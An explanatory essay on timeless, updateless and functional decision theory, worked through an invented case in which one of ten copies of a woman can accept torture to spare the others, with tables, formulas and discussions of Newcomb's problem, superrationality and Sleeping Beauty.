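# Timeless Decision Theory and Choosing One's Own Torture Across Copies

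## Decision theory, copies and the question

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. Most work in the field assumes that one agent's choice settles one act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Wei Dai and others dropped that assumption in timeless decision theory and its relatives, which they have developed since about 2009. An agent who follows these theories chooses as if deciding what all its copies do. This helps when copies need to coordinate, but it is uncomfortable when they can suffer, because the best policy for the whole group may involve the torture of one copy.

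A small case makes the problem concrete. A woman falls asleep, and overnight a machine turns her into ten copies: ten physical instances of the same agent, alike in memory, values and way of deciding at the moment of copying. They wake alone in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and each can read the number on her own door. Only the copy in room 1 has anything to decide. If she accepts torture, which is a loss of 50 to her, no other copy loses anything. If she refuses, all ten lose 10 each, herself included. She knew these rules before she fell asleep, so all the copies know them too. (The case is an invented illustration, and the sums on it are plain arithmetic rather than results from the literature.)

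Can the copy in room 1 rationally accept? The ten copies lose 50 in total if she accepts and 100 if she refuses. If she cares about every copy's losses as much as her own, and losses to different copies simply add up, she should accept. This hardly requires a new decision theory, since her acceptance directly spares the other nine. Accepting is harder to justify if she cares mainly about what she herself will go through, because she loses 50 by accepting and only 10 by refusing. She can read the number on her door, so she knows that she is not in room 4 or room 9, and that her agony will benefit only people in other rooms, even though they resemble her perfectly.

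This question is easily confused with a different one. A policy is a single rule that fixes what all the copies do for each thing they might observe, such as "accept if the door reads 1". Under that policy, the copy in room 1 has to make a sacrifice, and the question is whether an agent can rationally accept its own torture for the sake of other copies. The copy in room 7 loses 0 instead of 10 because the copy in room 1 is tortured, so the question for her is whether she may favour a policy whose harm falls on another copy.

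Nine of the ten copies do better under the policy, which gives them a reason to favour it, but the copy in room 1 still needs a reason of her own to carry it out. Suppose instead that the copy in room 2 holds the button and the copy in room 1 has no say. If the copy in room 2 presses it, the copy in room 1 suffers 50 and the others suffer nothing; if she doesn't, all ten suffer 10 each. Pressing is now better both for the copy who decides (0 against 10) and in total (50 against 100). If she should still hesitate, the reason must be a moral objection to using one person for the benefit of others, which no theory of prediction or correlation can supply. In the original case, the moral objection is weaker because the copy who decides is also the one who suffers, but the puzzle about rationality is much harder.

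### Torture or dust specks

Discussions of such trades rely heavily on a puzzle that does not involve copies. On 30 October 2007 Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, posted "Torture vs. Dust Specks". He asked readers whether they would prefer that one person be horribly tortured for fifty years or that 3^^^3 people each get a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye. Neither would happen to the reader. He called the answer obvious but did not say what it was.

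The number needs some unpacking, because later cases about copies borrow it. Nesov, in *Knuth's Up-Arrow Notation*, builds it up from ordinary powers:

- One arrow is exponentiation, so 3^3 = 27.
- Two arrows stack the powers: 3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987.
- Three arrows repeat the stacking: 3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3), which is a tower of threes 7,625,597,484,987 layers tall.

Three layers of that tower make 7.6 trillion. A fourth gives a number with about 3.6 trillion digits, and more than seven trillion layers remain. As Nesov points out, the roughly 10^80 atoms in the known universe would not be nearly enough to write out the final number in full.

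In a reply, evidently his own, under his later post *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”* (2008), Yudkowsky explains that he chose the number so that nobody would need to calculate. He also rules out distant consequences of the specks, such as car crashes, and says he used torture instead of killing because someone was bound to bring up the small chance that the victim would otherwise have lived forever. The remaining question is whether enough tiny harms can outweigh one enormous harm. People still argue about it. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) recently defended choosing the torture in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*.

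Replacing the strangers with copies of the chooser changes the puzzle by raising questions of decision theory. In the 2007 version, the chooser is safe either way, so her answer shows only how she weighs harms to other people. With copies, she may be the one who suffers, she may not know whether she is, and her way of deciding may be operating in many places at once.

### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

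The usual starting point is expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number for how good it is by the agent's own lights. To get the expected utility of an act, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, given the act, and adds up the results:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

A one-in-ten chance of losing 50, for example, has an expected utility of −5, so an agent who maximises expected utility prefers it to a certain loss of 10. Causal and evidential theorists both calculate expected utility this way, but they disagree about what "given the act" means.

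Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent holds fixed her beliefs about everything her act cannot influence and chooses the act with the best expected causal effects. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she treats each act as evidence. She supposes she has learned that she performed it, revises all her beliefs accordingly, and chooses the act she would be gladdest to learn she had chosen. The two theories almost always agree in ordinary life. For example, eating breakfast makes people less hungry, so learning that one has eaten breakfast is good news about one's hunger.

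They diverge in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick introduced to his fellow philosophers in 1969. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) gives a version in which a superintelligent Predictor sets out two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds 1,000 dollars, and box B is opaque. The player may take box B alone or take both. If the Predictor predicted that she would take only box B, it has put 1,000,000 dollars inside. If it predicted that she would take both, it has left box B empty. The Predictor has already left when she chooses, and she has seen it predict correctly in a thousand such games.

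| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

An agent who follows CDT compares the two acts while holding the contents of box B fixed. Let p be her probability that box B is full. Nothing she does now can alter the contents, so p is the same for both acts. Taking only box B has an expected value of p × 1,000,000 dollars, and taking both has an expected value of p × 1,000,000 + 1,000 dollars. Taking both is therefore worth 1,000 dollars more, whatever p is. This reasoning uses the dominance principle, under which an agent should choose an act that is better whether or not X holds, provided the choice cannot causally affect X. Yudkowsky adds a friend who can see into the back of box B but cannot signal to her. Whatever the friend sees, she would get more by taking both.

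An agent who follows EDT lets p depend on the act. Suppose the Predictor is right 99% of the time. Given that she takes only box B, she has a 99% chance of a million dollars, for an expected value of $990,000. Given that she takes both, she has a sure $1,000 and a 1% chance of a million more, for an expected value of $11,000. So she takes one box. If the Predictor's accuracy is a, one box is worth a × 1,000,000 and two boxes are worth 1,000 + (1 − a) × 1,000,000, so she takes one box whenever a is above 50.05%, which is barely better than chance.

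One-boxers point out that they get the million. Causal theorists reply that the Predictor has decided to reward irrational people. In Yudkowsky's comparison, a superintelligence could also pay everyone who believes that the sky is green, and no one would conclude that it is. Philosophers remain divided, with 39.0% taking both boxes and 31.2% taking one in the 2020 PhilPapers survey.

EDT also has a problem, which matters for copies because it shows that an agent cannot always use a correlation. Yudkowsky imagines a study in which 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of fifty, compared with 10% of those who do not. A second study then finds a gene that makes people both prone to abscesses and fond of gum. Among carriers, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die. Among everyone else, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing gum protects people in both groups, but a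 decision to chew is bad news because it suggests that the person has the gene. An agent who treats her choice only as evidence gives up gum and makes her own chances worse.

Some evidential theorists reply with the "tickle defence". The agent can already feel the craving, so she learns nothing new by chewing the gum. But Yudkowsky notes that the people who favour this defence generally think it also leads to taking both boxes. If so, it rescues EDT in the gum case but loses the million in Newcomb's problem.

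Yudkowsky's preliminary test for distinguishing the gum problem from the box problem, which even a causal theorist can accept, is whether the agent would benefit from making an irrevocable resolution in advance. Before the Predictor examines her, a follower of CDT has good reason to resolve to take only box B, because the resolution causes the Predictor to fill it, but she has no reason to resolve to avoid gum, because no resolution will change her genes. By that test, the numbered rooms look like the boxes, because the woman who is about to fall asleep can see that a resolution to accept, binding on whichever copy wakes in room 1, would do some good.

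### A prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

Newcomb's problem can be recreated with two copies of one program instead of a rather magical Predictor. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both end up better off if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players are two copies of one deterministic program in separate rooms, and each copy wants money only for itself. Each can send the other 1,000,000 dollars (cooperate) or keep 1,000 dollars (defect). A player who sends gets 1,000,000 if the other sends and 0 if not. A player who keeps gets 1,001,000 if the other sends and 1,000 if not. These are the four payoffs in Newcomb's problem, with the other copy's gift in place of the contents of box B. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem.

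The copies' choices match because a deterministic program that starts in the same state and receives the same inputs goes through the same steps and produces the same output. No signal passes between the rooms. One copy cannot outwit the other by planning to cooperate and switching at the last second, because the other switches at the same second. So either both copies get 1,000,000 or both get 1,000.

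CDT still recommends defection. The player can't causally affect the other room, so she assigns some probability p to her copy sending the money, holds p fixed, and finds that keeping the money pays 1,000 dollars more. If p is 1%, she values sending at 10,000 dollars, although if she did send, she would certainly receive a million. Her copy makes the same calculation, and they each go home with 1,000 dollars. A causal theorist can still insist that the calculation is right, because the copy will do whatever it does and, given that, defecting earns more. This is harder to accept here than in Newcomb's problem, because no one is rewarding irrationality and the player's estimate for one of her two options is off by a factor of a hundred.

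An agent who follows EDT cooperates even if she doesn't care about her copy, because sending the money is evidence that she will receive it. The copies need not be perfect. If small differences mean their choices match only some of the time, the calculation is the same as for an imperfect Predictor, and cooperation has the higher expected payoff once the choices match more than 50.05% of the time.

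This result does not carry over to the numbered rooms. The players in the dilemma receive identical inputs, whereas one of the ten copies reads "1" on her door and the others read something else. The other nine also have no choice to make, so there is no second act for hers to match. If she cares only about her own losses, she refuses under CDT because refusing causes her to lose 10 rather than 50. She also refuses under EDT, because the news that she will lose 10 is better than the news that she will lose 50. The fact that copies act alike is therefore not enough to persuade a self-interested copy in room 1 to accept. The ten copies do, however, share a policy, a single rule for what to do on reading each number.

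### Not knowing which copy one is

The door matters because it gives the copy information about herself. Suppose that a traveller falls asleep and wakes as two copies, one in Oslo in January and one in Lima, each in a hotel room with the shutters closed. She knows where both copies are, but even a complete map of the world would not help her work out which one she is. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty. With no evidence favouring either city, the natural probability is one half for each.

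That is enough to let her act. If putting on a heavy coat before going out is worth 4 to the copy in Oslo and −1 to the copy in Lima, the expected gain is ½ × 4 − ½ × 1 = 1.5, so she puts it on. The other copy has the same evidence and reasons in the same way, so she does too, and the copy in Lima goes out in summer wearing a heavy coat. She made no mistake, because the choice was a good one for someone who could have been in either place.

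Before they look at their doors, the ten copies are in the traveller's position. Each gives herself a one-in-ten chance of being in room 1. If the copy there is going to accept, each faces a one-in-ten chance of losing 50, an expected loss of 5. If the copy there is going to refuse, each faces a certain loss of 10. So all ten hope, out of pure self-interest, that whoever is in room 1 accepts. When they look, nine are relieved to find that they are in other rooms. The tenth discards the possibilities that her room number rules out, which decision theorists call updating, and finds that she is now certain to lose 50 if she accepts.

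Nothing about the rooms, the rules or the losses has changed, only her knowledge of where she stands in them. Under CDT and EDT in their usual forms she updates first and chooses afterwards, so a self-interested copy refuses, and the policy that all ten were hoping for a moment ago collapses in the one room where it mattered. Three newer theories start from the thought that her choice is more than a single act in a single room:

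- Timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky published in 2010, has the agent choose as if setting the output of the computation that her copies and predictors also run or model.
- Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, has her choose the policy that is best by the probabilities she held before any observation.
- Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, has her ask what would follow if her decision function gave a different output.

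The differences between these similar-sounding decision theories start to matter in room 1. The copy there has already read the door, and a theory that lets her use what she read may give her a different answer from one that does not.

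## How timeless and updateless theories choose for every copy at once

Under CDT and EDT, the copy in room 1 asks what follows if she, one woman in one room, accepts. Under the newer theories, TDT, UDT and FDT, she asks what follows if her reasoning reaches one conclusion or another. The same reasoning may also be going on in other rooms, or in a predictor's model of her, and it will reach the same conclusion there. The procedure differs slightly among the three theories.

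### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky starts from causal graphs, which causal theorists already use. A causal graph has a node for each relevant fact and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. TDT adds one more kind of node. An agent who follows it does this:

1. She draws the causal graph of her situation, including her copies and any predictors.
2. She adds a node for the computation she is now carrying out, with an arrow to every physical event that depends on its result, such as her own act, her copies' acts and a predictor's simulation of her.
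3. She updates on everything she has observed.
4. She sets the new node to each possible output in turn, follows the arrows, and works out the expected utility.
5. She outputs the option with the highest expected utility.

The added node stands for a piece of mathematics, so it has no location. Someone who enters the same long sum into two calculators doesn't know what they will show, but she knows the displays will match because the sum has only one answer. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, an earlier post quoted in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), states the rule: "You treat your choice as determining the result of the logical computation". Every physical instance of the computation then produces that result.

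In Newcomb's problem, the new node has an arrow to the player's choice and another to the simulation that the Predictor ran earlier. If she sets the node to "take one box", the simulation also takes one box, the Predictor fills box B, and she gets 1,000,000 dollars. If she sets it to "take both", she gets only 1,000 dollars, so she takes one box.

TDT agrees with EDT about the boxes, but it agrees with CDT about the gum. Yudkowsky supposes that carriers of the gene run one decision procedure and non-carriers run another. The gene determines which computation a person runs, but it can't change what that computation outputs, and the output can't change the gene. An agent who sets her node to "chew" therefore doesn't change her chance of carrying the gene. Gum protects her whether or not she has the gene, so she chews.

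Step 4 is odd because the agent tries out several outputs of a deterministic computation, which can have only one. The others are logically impossible, like a calculator correctly showing that 7 × 8 is 54. Yudkowsky accepts this, but argues that the agent doesn't yet know which outputs are impossible. He contrasts her with a causal theorist who faces a perfect simulation of herself and evaluates a world she could know to be impossible, in which one computation gives two different results. He postpones a formal statement of the algorithm, and he handles imperfect predictors by drawing an arrow with a probability attached, which he considers somewhat ad hoc.

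Step 3 matters most for a copy who has just read the number on her door. She now knows that she is in room 1, and she assumes this in every comparison she makes afterwards.

### Updateless decision theory

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai removed that step. He asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which has its own source code and a data string containing all its memories and observations, and must return an output. The physical world is a larger program that runs this algorithm in one or more places. Choosing an output means choosing how every program that calls the algorithm with the same input will continue.

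In its later form, which picks whole policies, the procedure is:

1. List the ways the world might be, with the probability of each before any observation.
2. List the policies, each of which assigns an act to every possible observation.
3. For each policy, work out how good each possible world would be if every copy followed it, multiply by that world's prior probability, and add up the results.
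4. Select the policy with the highest total.
5. Look at the actual observation and do what the policy says.

With w for a possible world and π for a policy, the quantity to maximise is

EU(π) = Σ P(w) × U(w, π)

The agent uses the observation only at the last step, to look up an instruction, and the observation never changes P(w). Dai's own formula is related but more general. His agent cares about a list of programs, any of which might be the universe, and picks the output Y that maximises Σ P_Y(E1, E2, …) × U(E1, E2, …), where E1, E2, … are the histories of those programs as they run. The probabilities P_Y come from what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine", and he leaves open how to build one.

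In his first example, the missing update changes the agent's choice. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for 100 dollars. If it lands tails, he gives her 10,000 dollars, but only if he predicts that she would have paid after heads. Suppose the predictor never errs and the agent starts with 100 dollars. A policy of paying leaves her with nothing after heads and 10,100 dollars after tails, an average of 5,050 dollars, while a policy of refusing leaves her with 100 dollars either way. A follower of UDT therefore pays, even when she can see that the coin has landed heads and she will get nothing in return. A follower of TDT who has updated on heads refuses, because paying would cost her 100 dollars and gain her nothing.

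An agent who never updates can still use evidence. In another of Dai's examples, the agent must state the probability of red before each draw from an urn of five red and five white balls, and she scores higher for greater accuracy. Her best policy is to state the share of red among the remaining balls, which is 1/2 at first and then 4/9 if the first ball was red. An ordinary Bayesian who updated after every draw would give the same numbers.

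Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call this "policy selection" and give a short argument for it. Someone who selects policies can always pick the policy of acting as if she had updated, so she keeps every option an updating agent has. The updating agent cannot always act on the best policy. But the argument depends on judging policies from before the observation, and the copy in room 1 may well ask why she should still judge them that way.

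A policy gives only one instruction for each observation, so copies who have seen exactly the same things must act alike. Copies who have seen different things can receive different instructions, but Dai's first version handled this case badly. Suppose two copies wake with the numbers 1 and 2. Each picks A or B, and each gets 10 dollars if their picks differ. In the first version, the copy with number 1 chose only her own output and asked what it implied about the other's. If her pick implied that the other copy picked the same letter, both options looked worthless. If it implied that the other copy picked the opposite letter, both options looked equally good, so she might as well pick A. The copy with number 2 might as well pick A for the same reason, leaving both with nothing.

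In Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, each copy first chooses among the four complete policies. "A if your number is 1, B if it is 2" is one of the two best. Both copies choose the same policy because they run the same search, and each then takes the action it assigns to her number. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on LessWrong, where Dai published the idea, describes a version with a coin. The agent sees how the coin landed and asks for 10 or 20 dollars, but she gets nothing unless she would have asked for the same amount had it landed the other way. Under the first version of UDT, an agent who starts out expecting her counterpart in the other outcome to ask for 10 may also ask for 10, whereas under UDT 1.1 she always asks for 20.

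### What functional decision theory keeps

FDT combines parts of TDT and UDT. *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* explains that an FDT agent supposes her decision function gives a different output and lets everything that depends on that output change with it, including a predictor's forecast and an identical copy's act. This part comes from TDT, which represents the output as an added node. Yudkowsky and Soares took from UDT the idea of choosing without first updating on the observation, and one version of FDT selects whole policies, as UDT 1.1 does.

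| Theory | What the agent supposes to be different | Does she update first? |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Her own act and its effects | Yes |
| EDT | Her own act and everything it is evidence about | Yes |
| TDT | The output of her computation, wherever it runs | Yes |
| UDT | Her policy, for all copies and observations | No |
| FDT | The output of her decision function, or her policy | No |

The two camps still disagree on how to reason about what would happen if a computation had a different output. According to Soares, quoted on LessWrong, Dai does not endorse FDT's reliance on causal graphs. Dai would rather treat "this program outputs Y" as a mathematical statement the agent is unsure about, and condition on it as an evidential decision theorist conditions on an act.

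Neither method is complete. Soares and Fallenstein point out that to draw the graph TDT uses, one needs a way to recognise the agent's algorithm wherever it occurs, even if someone has rewritten it in another programming language or disguised it. The graph must also show how an opponent's choice depends on the agent's algorithm when the opponent copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. No one has a general recipe for drawing such graphs. In the numbered rooms, the set-up identifies the agent's algorithm by stipulating that the ten copies are exact.

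### Solving the numbered rooms

In UDT, the case has one possible world, with probability 1, in which ten copies run the same procedure on ten different inputs. Only the input "1" leads to a choice, so there are two policies, "accept if the door reads 1" and "refuse if the door reads 1". Accepting loses 50 in total, or 5 per copy, and refusing loses 100, or 10 per copy. If the agent counts every copy's loss equally, the best policy is to accept.

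If there are N copies, the torture does harm T, and each copy loses L when the one in room 1 refuses, then accepting is better whenever T is less than N × L. When T is 50 and L is 10, the two policies are equally good with five copies, and accepting is better with six. Randomizing doesn't help. With ten copies, if the one in room 1 accepts with probability q, the expected total harm is 100 − 50q, which is lowest when q is 1.

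A follower of CDT or TDT who cares equally about every copy also accepts after reading the door. The theories lead to different choices only when she gives her own losses extra weight.

Soares and Fallenstein also describe a way of running UDT without a graph. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a mathematical proof that some available policy leads to each one, and returns the first policy for which it finds a proof. In the rooms, it would start with a total loss of 50, find a short proof that accepting leads to that loss, and return accepting.

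If this version of the procedure could prove that the agent will not accept, it could also prove that accepting leads to any outcome, because a contradiction implies everything. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a program that always outputs "Low". When the procedure is used to find that program's best policy, it can wrongly return "Medium" even when "High" would lead to a better outcome. They report that this problem does not arise when the procedure evaluates its own choice. If it could prove that it would not pick some policy, it would pick that policy, and the proof would be false. But this version only finds policies whose outcomes it can prove, so it is poorly suited to problems that involve chance.

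Suppose that all ten copies have a button as well as a number. Each copy who presses loses 50, and if nobody presses, each copy loses 10. There are 2^10 = 1,024 policies that don't involve chance. In the ten best, exactly one copy presses, for a total loss of 50. Any of these ten works as long as all the copies follow the same one. They will, because they search the same list in the same order and break ties in the same way. If they all follow "press if your door reads 4", the copy with that number presses and the other nine don't.

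### When the doors have no numbers

This arrangement doesn't work without the numbers, because each copy wakes in an identical room with an identical button and can't tell herself apart from the others. The copies all observe the same thing, so if their procedure is deterministic, either all ten volunteer for torture and lose 50 each, or none does and they lose 10 each. The better policy is for nobody to volunteer, but the average loss is still 5 more per copy than it was with the numbers.

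The copies can recover part of that by using chance. *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* distinguishes a mixed policy, in which the agent tosses one coin at the outset to pick an entire plan, from a behavioural policy, in which she tosses a new coin at each decision. A coin that the woman tosses before she falls asleep doesn't help her copies, because they all remember the same result and do the same thing. They need ten separate coins that can land differently. A random-number program would also fail if every copy started it from the same state.

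Suppose that each copy volunteers with probability p, independently of the others. She loses T if she volunteers. She loses L if nobody volunteers, which means that all N copies, herself included, hold back. The probability of that is (1 − p)^N, so her expected loss is

loss per copy = pT + (1 − p)^N × L

The calculation that follows is ordinary calculus on the invented case, not a result from the literature. Raising p slightly adds to the first term at a rate of T and reduces the second at a rate of NL(1 − p)^(N−1). The loss is lowest where the two rates are equal:

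T = NL(1 − p)^(N−1)

Solving for p gives

p = 1 − (T/(NL))^(1/(N−1))

This holds when T is less than NL. If T is larger, the best p is zero. With N = 10, T = 50 and L = 10, the ratio T/(NL) is one half, and its ninth root is about 0.926, so p is about 0.074. The expected loss per copy is about 8.3, of which about 3.7 (50 × 0.074) comes from torture and about 4.6 (10 × 0.463) comes from the cases in which nobody volunteers.

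| Probability that each copy volunteers | Expected loss per copy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 |
| 0.05 | 8.5 |
| 0.074 | 8.3 |
| 0.10 | 8.5 |
| 0.20 | 11.1 |
| 1 | 50.0 |

With the best probability, nobody volunteers 46% of the time, exactly one copy does 37% of the time, and two or more do 17% of the time, so that at least one suffers for nothing. If p is above about 0.17, the copies do worse than if none ever volunteered. Larger groups do better. With 100 copies and the same stakes, the best p is about 0.03 and the loss is about 2 per copy, although door numbers would reduce it to 0.5.

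Ten unrelated people who each cared only about themselves would not volunteer. Someone who chooses independently of the others loses 50 if she volunteers, whatever they do, and at most 10 if she doesn't. Volunteering is always worse for her because T exceeds L, so nobody volunteers and each person loses 10.

An agent can care about everyone and still go wrong if she treats the other copies' choices as fixed. Suppose that each copy counts all ten losses equally and expects the other nine to hold back. She volunteers, because that would cut the total loss from 100 to 50. The other nine reason the same way, so all ten volunteer and the total loss is 500. A copy who sees that she is setting p, the probability of volunteering, for all ten would never choose 1. At the best p, the chance that the other nine all hold back is one half. One more volunteer would then add 50 to the total loss but have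 a one-half chance of preventing a loss of 100, so the expected total would not change.

The copies also don't need to care about each other to choose 0.074. The formula gives each copy's own expected loss, so a selfish copy who knows that all ten will use the same p wants the same p as an altruistic one. TDT and UDT agree at this stage because the copies have no number to update on. They can disagree again once the coin has landed, because a copy whose coin tells her to volunteer is in much the same position as the copy who has read "1" on her door.

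### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described this kind of reasoning in 1983 and called it superrationality. Yudkowsky presents TDT as a formal version of Hofstadter's idea. "Super" here has the same sense as in "superorganism", as Oesterheld explains in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, and doesn't mean that the reasoners are unusually clever.

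In Oesterheld's version of Hofstadter's game, twenty people receive the same letter, and each must reply with C or D without consulting the others. Replying C adds 2 dollars to everyone else's payment, while replying D adds 5 dollars to the sender's own. Each person cares only about her own money, and D pays her 5 dollars more than C whatever the others do. Yet they get only 5 dollars each if all twenty send D, compared with 19 × 2 = 38 dollars each if all twenty send C. If the twenty are exact copies in identical circumstances, those are the only two possible results, so a copy who understands this sends C.

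Hofstadter, in a passage Oesterheld quotes, says that the letter calls for reasoning and leaves nothing to choose: "Schoolchildren do not choose what 507 divided by 13 is; they figure it out." If good reasoning leads one rational person to C, it leads every rational person to C. The sender therefore has no magical power over the nineteen other people, though it can sound that way.

Sending C can be worthwhile even if the players aren't exact copies. It costs the sender 5 dollars, and each C from someone else brings her 2 dollars. She therefore gains on average if she can expect over 2.5 more Cs from the other nineteen when she sends C than when she doesn't, a difference of about 13 percentage points in each person's chance of sending C. Oesterheld thinks that correlations between ordinary people will seldom be close to perfect. He says that even if he received such a letter himself, he wouldn't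 think his decision nearly settled what the others did.

New information can also stop a person's choice from being useful evidence about what others will choose. In another of Oesterheld's cases, a participant has already written C on her card when a postal worker with an almost perfect record tells her that 18 of the other 19 will send D. She can now learn almost nothing new about their choices from her own, so she changes her reply to D. Every other participant hears a similar forecast and does the same, which is why the forecasts are right. The forecast is useful to each participant individually, but they would all have been better off if none of them had heard one. If they could have committed to C before speaking to the postal worker, whatever he might say, they would have had reason to expect better forecasts. Oesterheld takes this as a reason to build updatelessness into how one decides.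 Learning the door number has a similar effect on the copy in room 1.

In Hofstadter's game, though, every player has to do the same thing, so players who reason alike can all send C. The rooms require one volunteer out of ten, so the players there also need something to distinguish them, such as numbers or coin flips. Whatever they use, one of them will learn from it that she is the unlucky one.

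### Which copy is "you"

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith found it magical that, if a copy of him light-years away draws whatever he draws, he can in effect write on a whiteboard that no signal from him could reach in time. Nate Soares replied that the puzzle comes from using "you" for one particular body. When two copies are in identical rooms and have seen the same things, he argued, someone who knew every physical detail of both rooms would have nothing left to learn about which copy is you. On his view both are you, so when you act, both bodies move, and neither needs to influence the other.

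Soares compared this to a quantum coin that someone has tossed but not yet looked at. On the many-worlds picture he assumes, she will become one person who has seen heads and another who has seen tails. Before she looks, it makes no sense to ask which of the two she is, because they haven't yet separated.

Soares also distinguished a person from her way of deciding. Two players may do the same simple calculation in a game and reach the same answer, yet draw completely different pictures if asked. Soares would say that the shared calculation governs both players, not that either controls the other, and that sharing this much reasoning is enough for cooperation. Carlsmith answered that he identifies with his full self, so a squid-like creature ten light-years away that shared his decision procedure would still seem to him like something else that he controlled. He found Soares's way of talking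 coherent but suspected that they would soon be debating the best use of words, and Soares allowed that the question might come down to how one defines "you".

Much of this reasoning holds even if Soares is wrong and there is a further fact that makes one of two indistinguishable copies you and the other somebody else. The copies' procedures still give the same output, so selfish followers of TDT or UDT still cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma between copies. The best p in the rooms without numbers also stays at 0.074, because every copy's expected loss depends on p in the same way.

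The difference shows in the numbered rooms. If there is a further fact, the copy in room 1 was there before she looked at her door, and the policy of accepting was never going to benefit her. Her one-in-ten chance of being there measured only her ignorance. She can agree that accepting looked like a good bet before she looked, and still object that the 5 per copy is an average over ten different people, one of whom suffers for the benefit of the other nine.

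On Soares's account, the copies are one person only until their observations differ. After that, "me" refers only to the copy who says it. By the time anyone has to accept torture, the ten have read ten different numbers, so the copy in room 1 is no longer the same person as the copy in room 7. The total of 50 against 100 can then affect a copy's choice only if she cares about the other nine copies' losses.

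## Whose suffering the agent counts

A decision theory takes the agent's values as given. In UDT's formula for choosing a policy, U(w, π) is how good the agent considers a possible world w under policy π. Two agents could both apply UDT correctly and still act differently in room 1, if one wants all ten copies to suffer less and the other cares only about the suffering of whichever copy wakes in room 1.

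The table shows the results for the numbered rooms under six ways of valuing the copies. As before, the case is invented and the calculations are simple arithmetic.

| What the agent wants to keep low | If room 1 accepts | If room 1 refuses | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copies' total loss | 50 | 100 | Accept |
| The copies' average loss | 5 | 10 | Accept |
| Her own expected loss, before she reads the door | 5 | 10 | Accept |
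| Her own loss, after she reads "1" | 50 | 10 | Refuse |
| Her own loss plus w times each other copy's loss | 50 | 10 + 90w | Accept if w is above 4/9 |
| The loss of the worst-off copy | 50 | 10 | Refuse |

The weight w is how much the copy in room 1 cares about another copy's loss compared with her own. If she cares half as much about each of the others as about herself, she accepts the torture (50 against 55). If she cares a third as much, she refuses (50 against 40). For N copies, a torture of T and a loss of L, she accepts when

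w > (T − L) / ((N − 1) × L)

With 100 copies instead of ten, a weight just above 0.04 is enough. So even a mostly selfish copy can have a reason to accept if enough others benefit.

An agent who cares only about the worst-off copy refuses however many copies there are. Even with a million copies, she compares only the worst loss under each choice, which is 50 if she accepts and 10 if she refuses. She would also refuse a loss of 11, which seems absurdly cautious when accepting it would spare a million others a loss of 10 each. The same rule looks much more reasonable when the loss she refuses is fifty years of torture.

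### Sleeping Beauty and the price of a coupon

Total and average concern agree in the numbered rooms because there are ten copies whatever anyone does. They can disagree when chance determines the number of copies. The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. After heads, they wake her on Monday only. After tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of the day, and wake her again on Tuesday. She can't tell these wakings apart. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

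"Halfers" say 1/2, because Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up and has learned nothing since. "Thirders" say 1/3, because only one of the three possible wakings follows heads. Repeating the experiment doesn't settle the argument, because if Beauty always guesses tails, she is right in half of the experiments but at two thirds of the wakings.

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, sets the probability aside and asks how much Beauty should pay at each waking for a coupon worth £1 if the coin landed tails.

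Suppose the price is x and she adds up the gains from all her wakings. After tails, she gains 1 − x at each of two wakings, and after heads, she loses x at her only waking. Her expected gain, calculated on Sunday, is ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2, so she should buy at any price below £2/3. If she averages over her wakings instead, the gain after tails counts once. Her expected gain is then ½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x, so she should pay no more than £1/2. She bets like a thirder if she adds and like a halfer if she averages, although both calculations use a probability of one half for tails.

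It is harder to work out what a selfish agent would pay because, as Armstrong points out, selfishness is harder to define than altruism. He uses a version with no original Beauty, in which the experimenters create either Beauty or Snow White after heads and both after tails. There is a 1/4 chance that only Beauty exists, a 1/4 chance that only Snow White does, and a 1/2 chance that both do. A physically selfish Beauty cares only about her own body, so a world that contains only Snow White is worth 0 to her. Her expected gain is ¼ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − 3x/4, and she pays up to £2/3. A psychologically selfish Beauty also ignores Snow White when both exist, but after heads she cares about whichever woman exists, because that woman has exactly her mind. Her expected gain is ½ − x, and she pays up to £1/2.

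The same split can decide whether someone risks torture. Suppose, in another invented case, that one woman wakes if a coin lands heads and ten copies of her wake if it lands tails, all in identical, unnumbered rooms with a button. After heads, the woman is tortured only if she presses the button, a loss of 50. After tails, each copy loses 10 unless she presses it. The copies can't tell how the coin landed, so either they all press or none does.

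| Agent | Highest coupon price (Armstrong) | Expected loss if they press | Expected loss if they don't | Presses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up all copies | £2/3 | 25 | 50 | Yes |
| Averages over copies | £1/2 | 25 | 5 | No |
| Physically selfish | £2/3 | 2.5 | 5 | Yes |
| Psychologically selfish | £1/2 | 25 | 5 | No |

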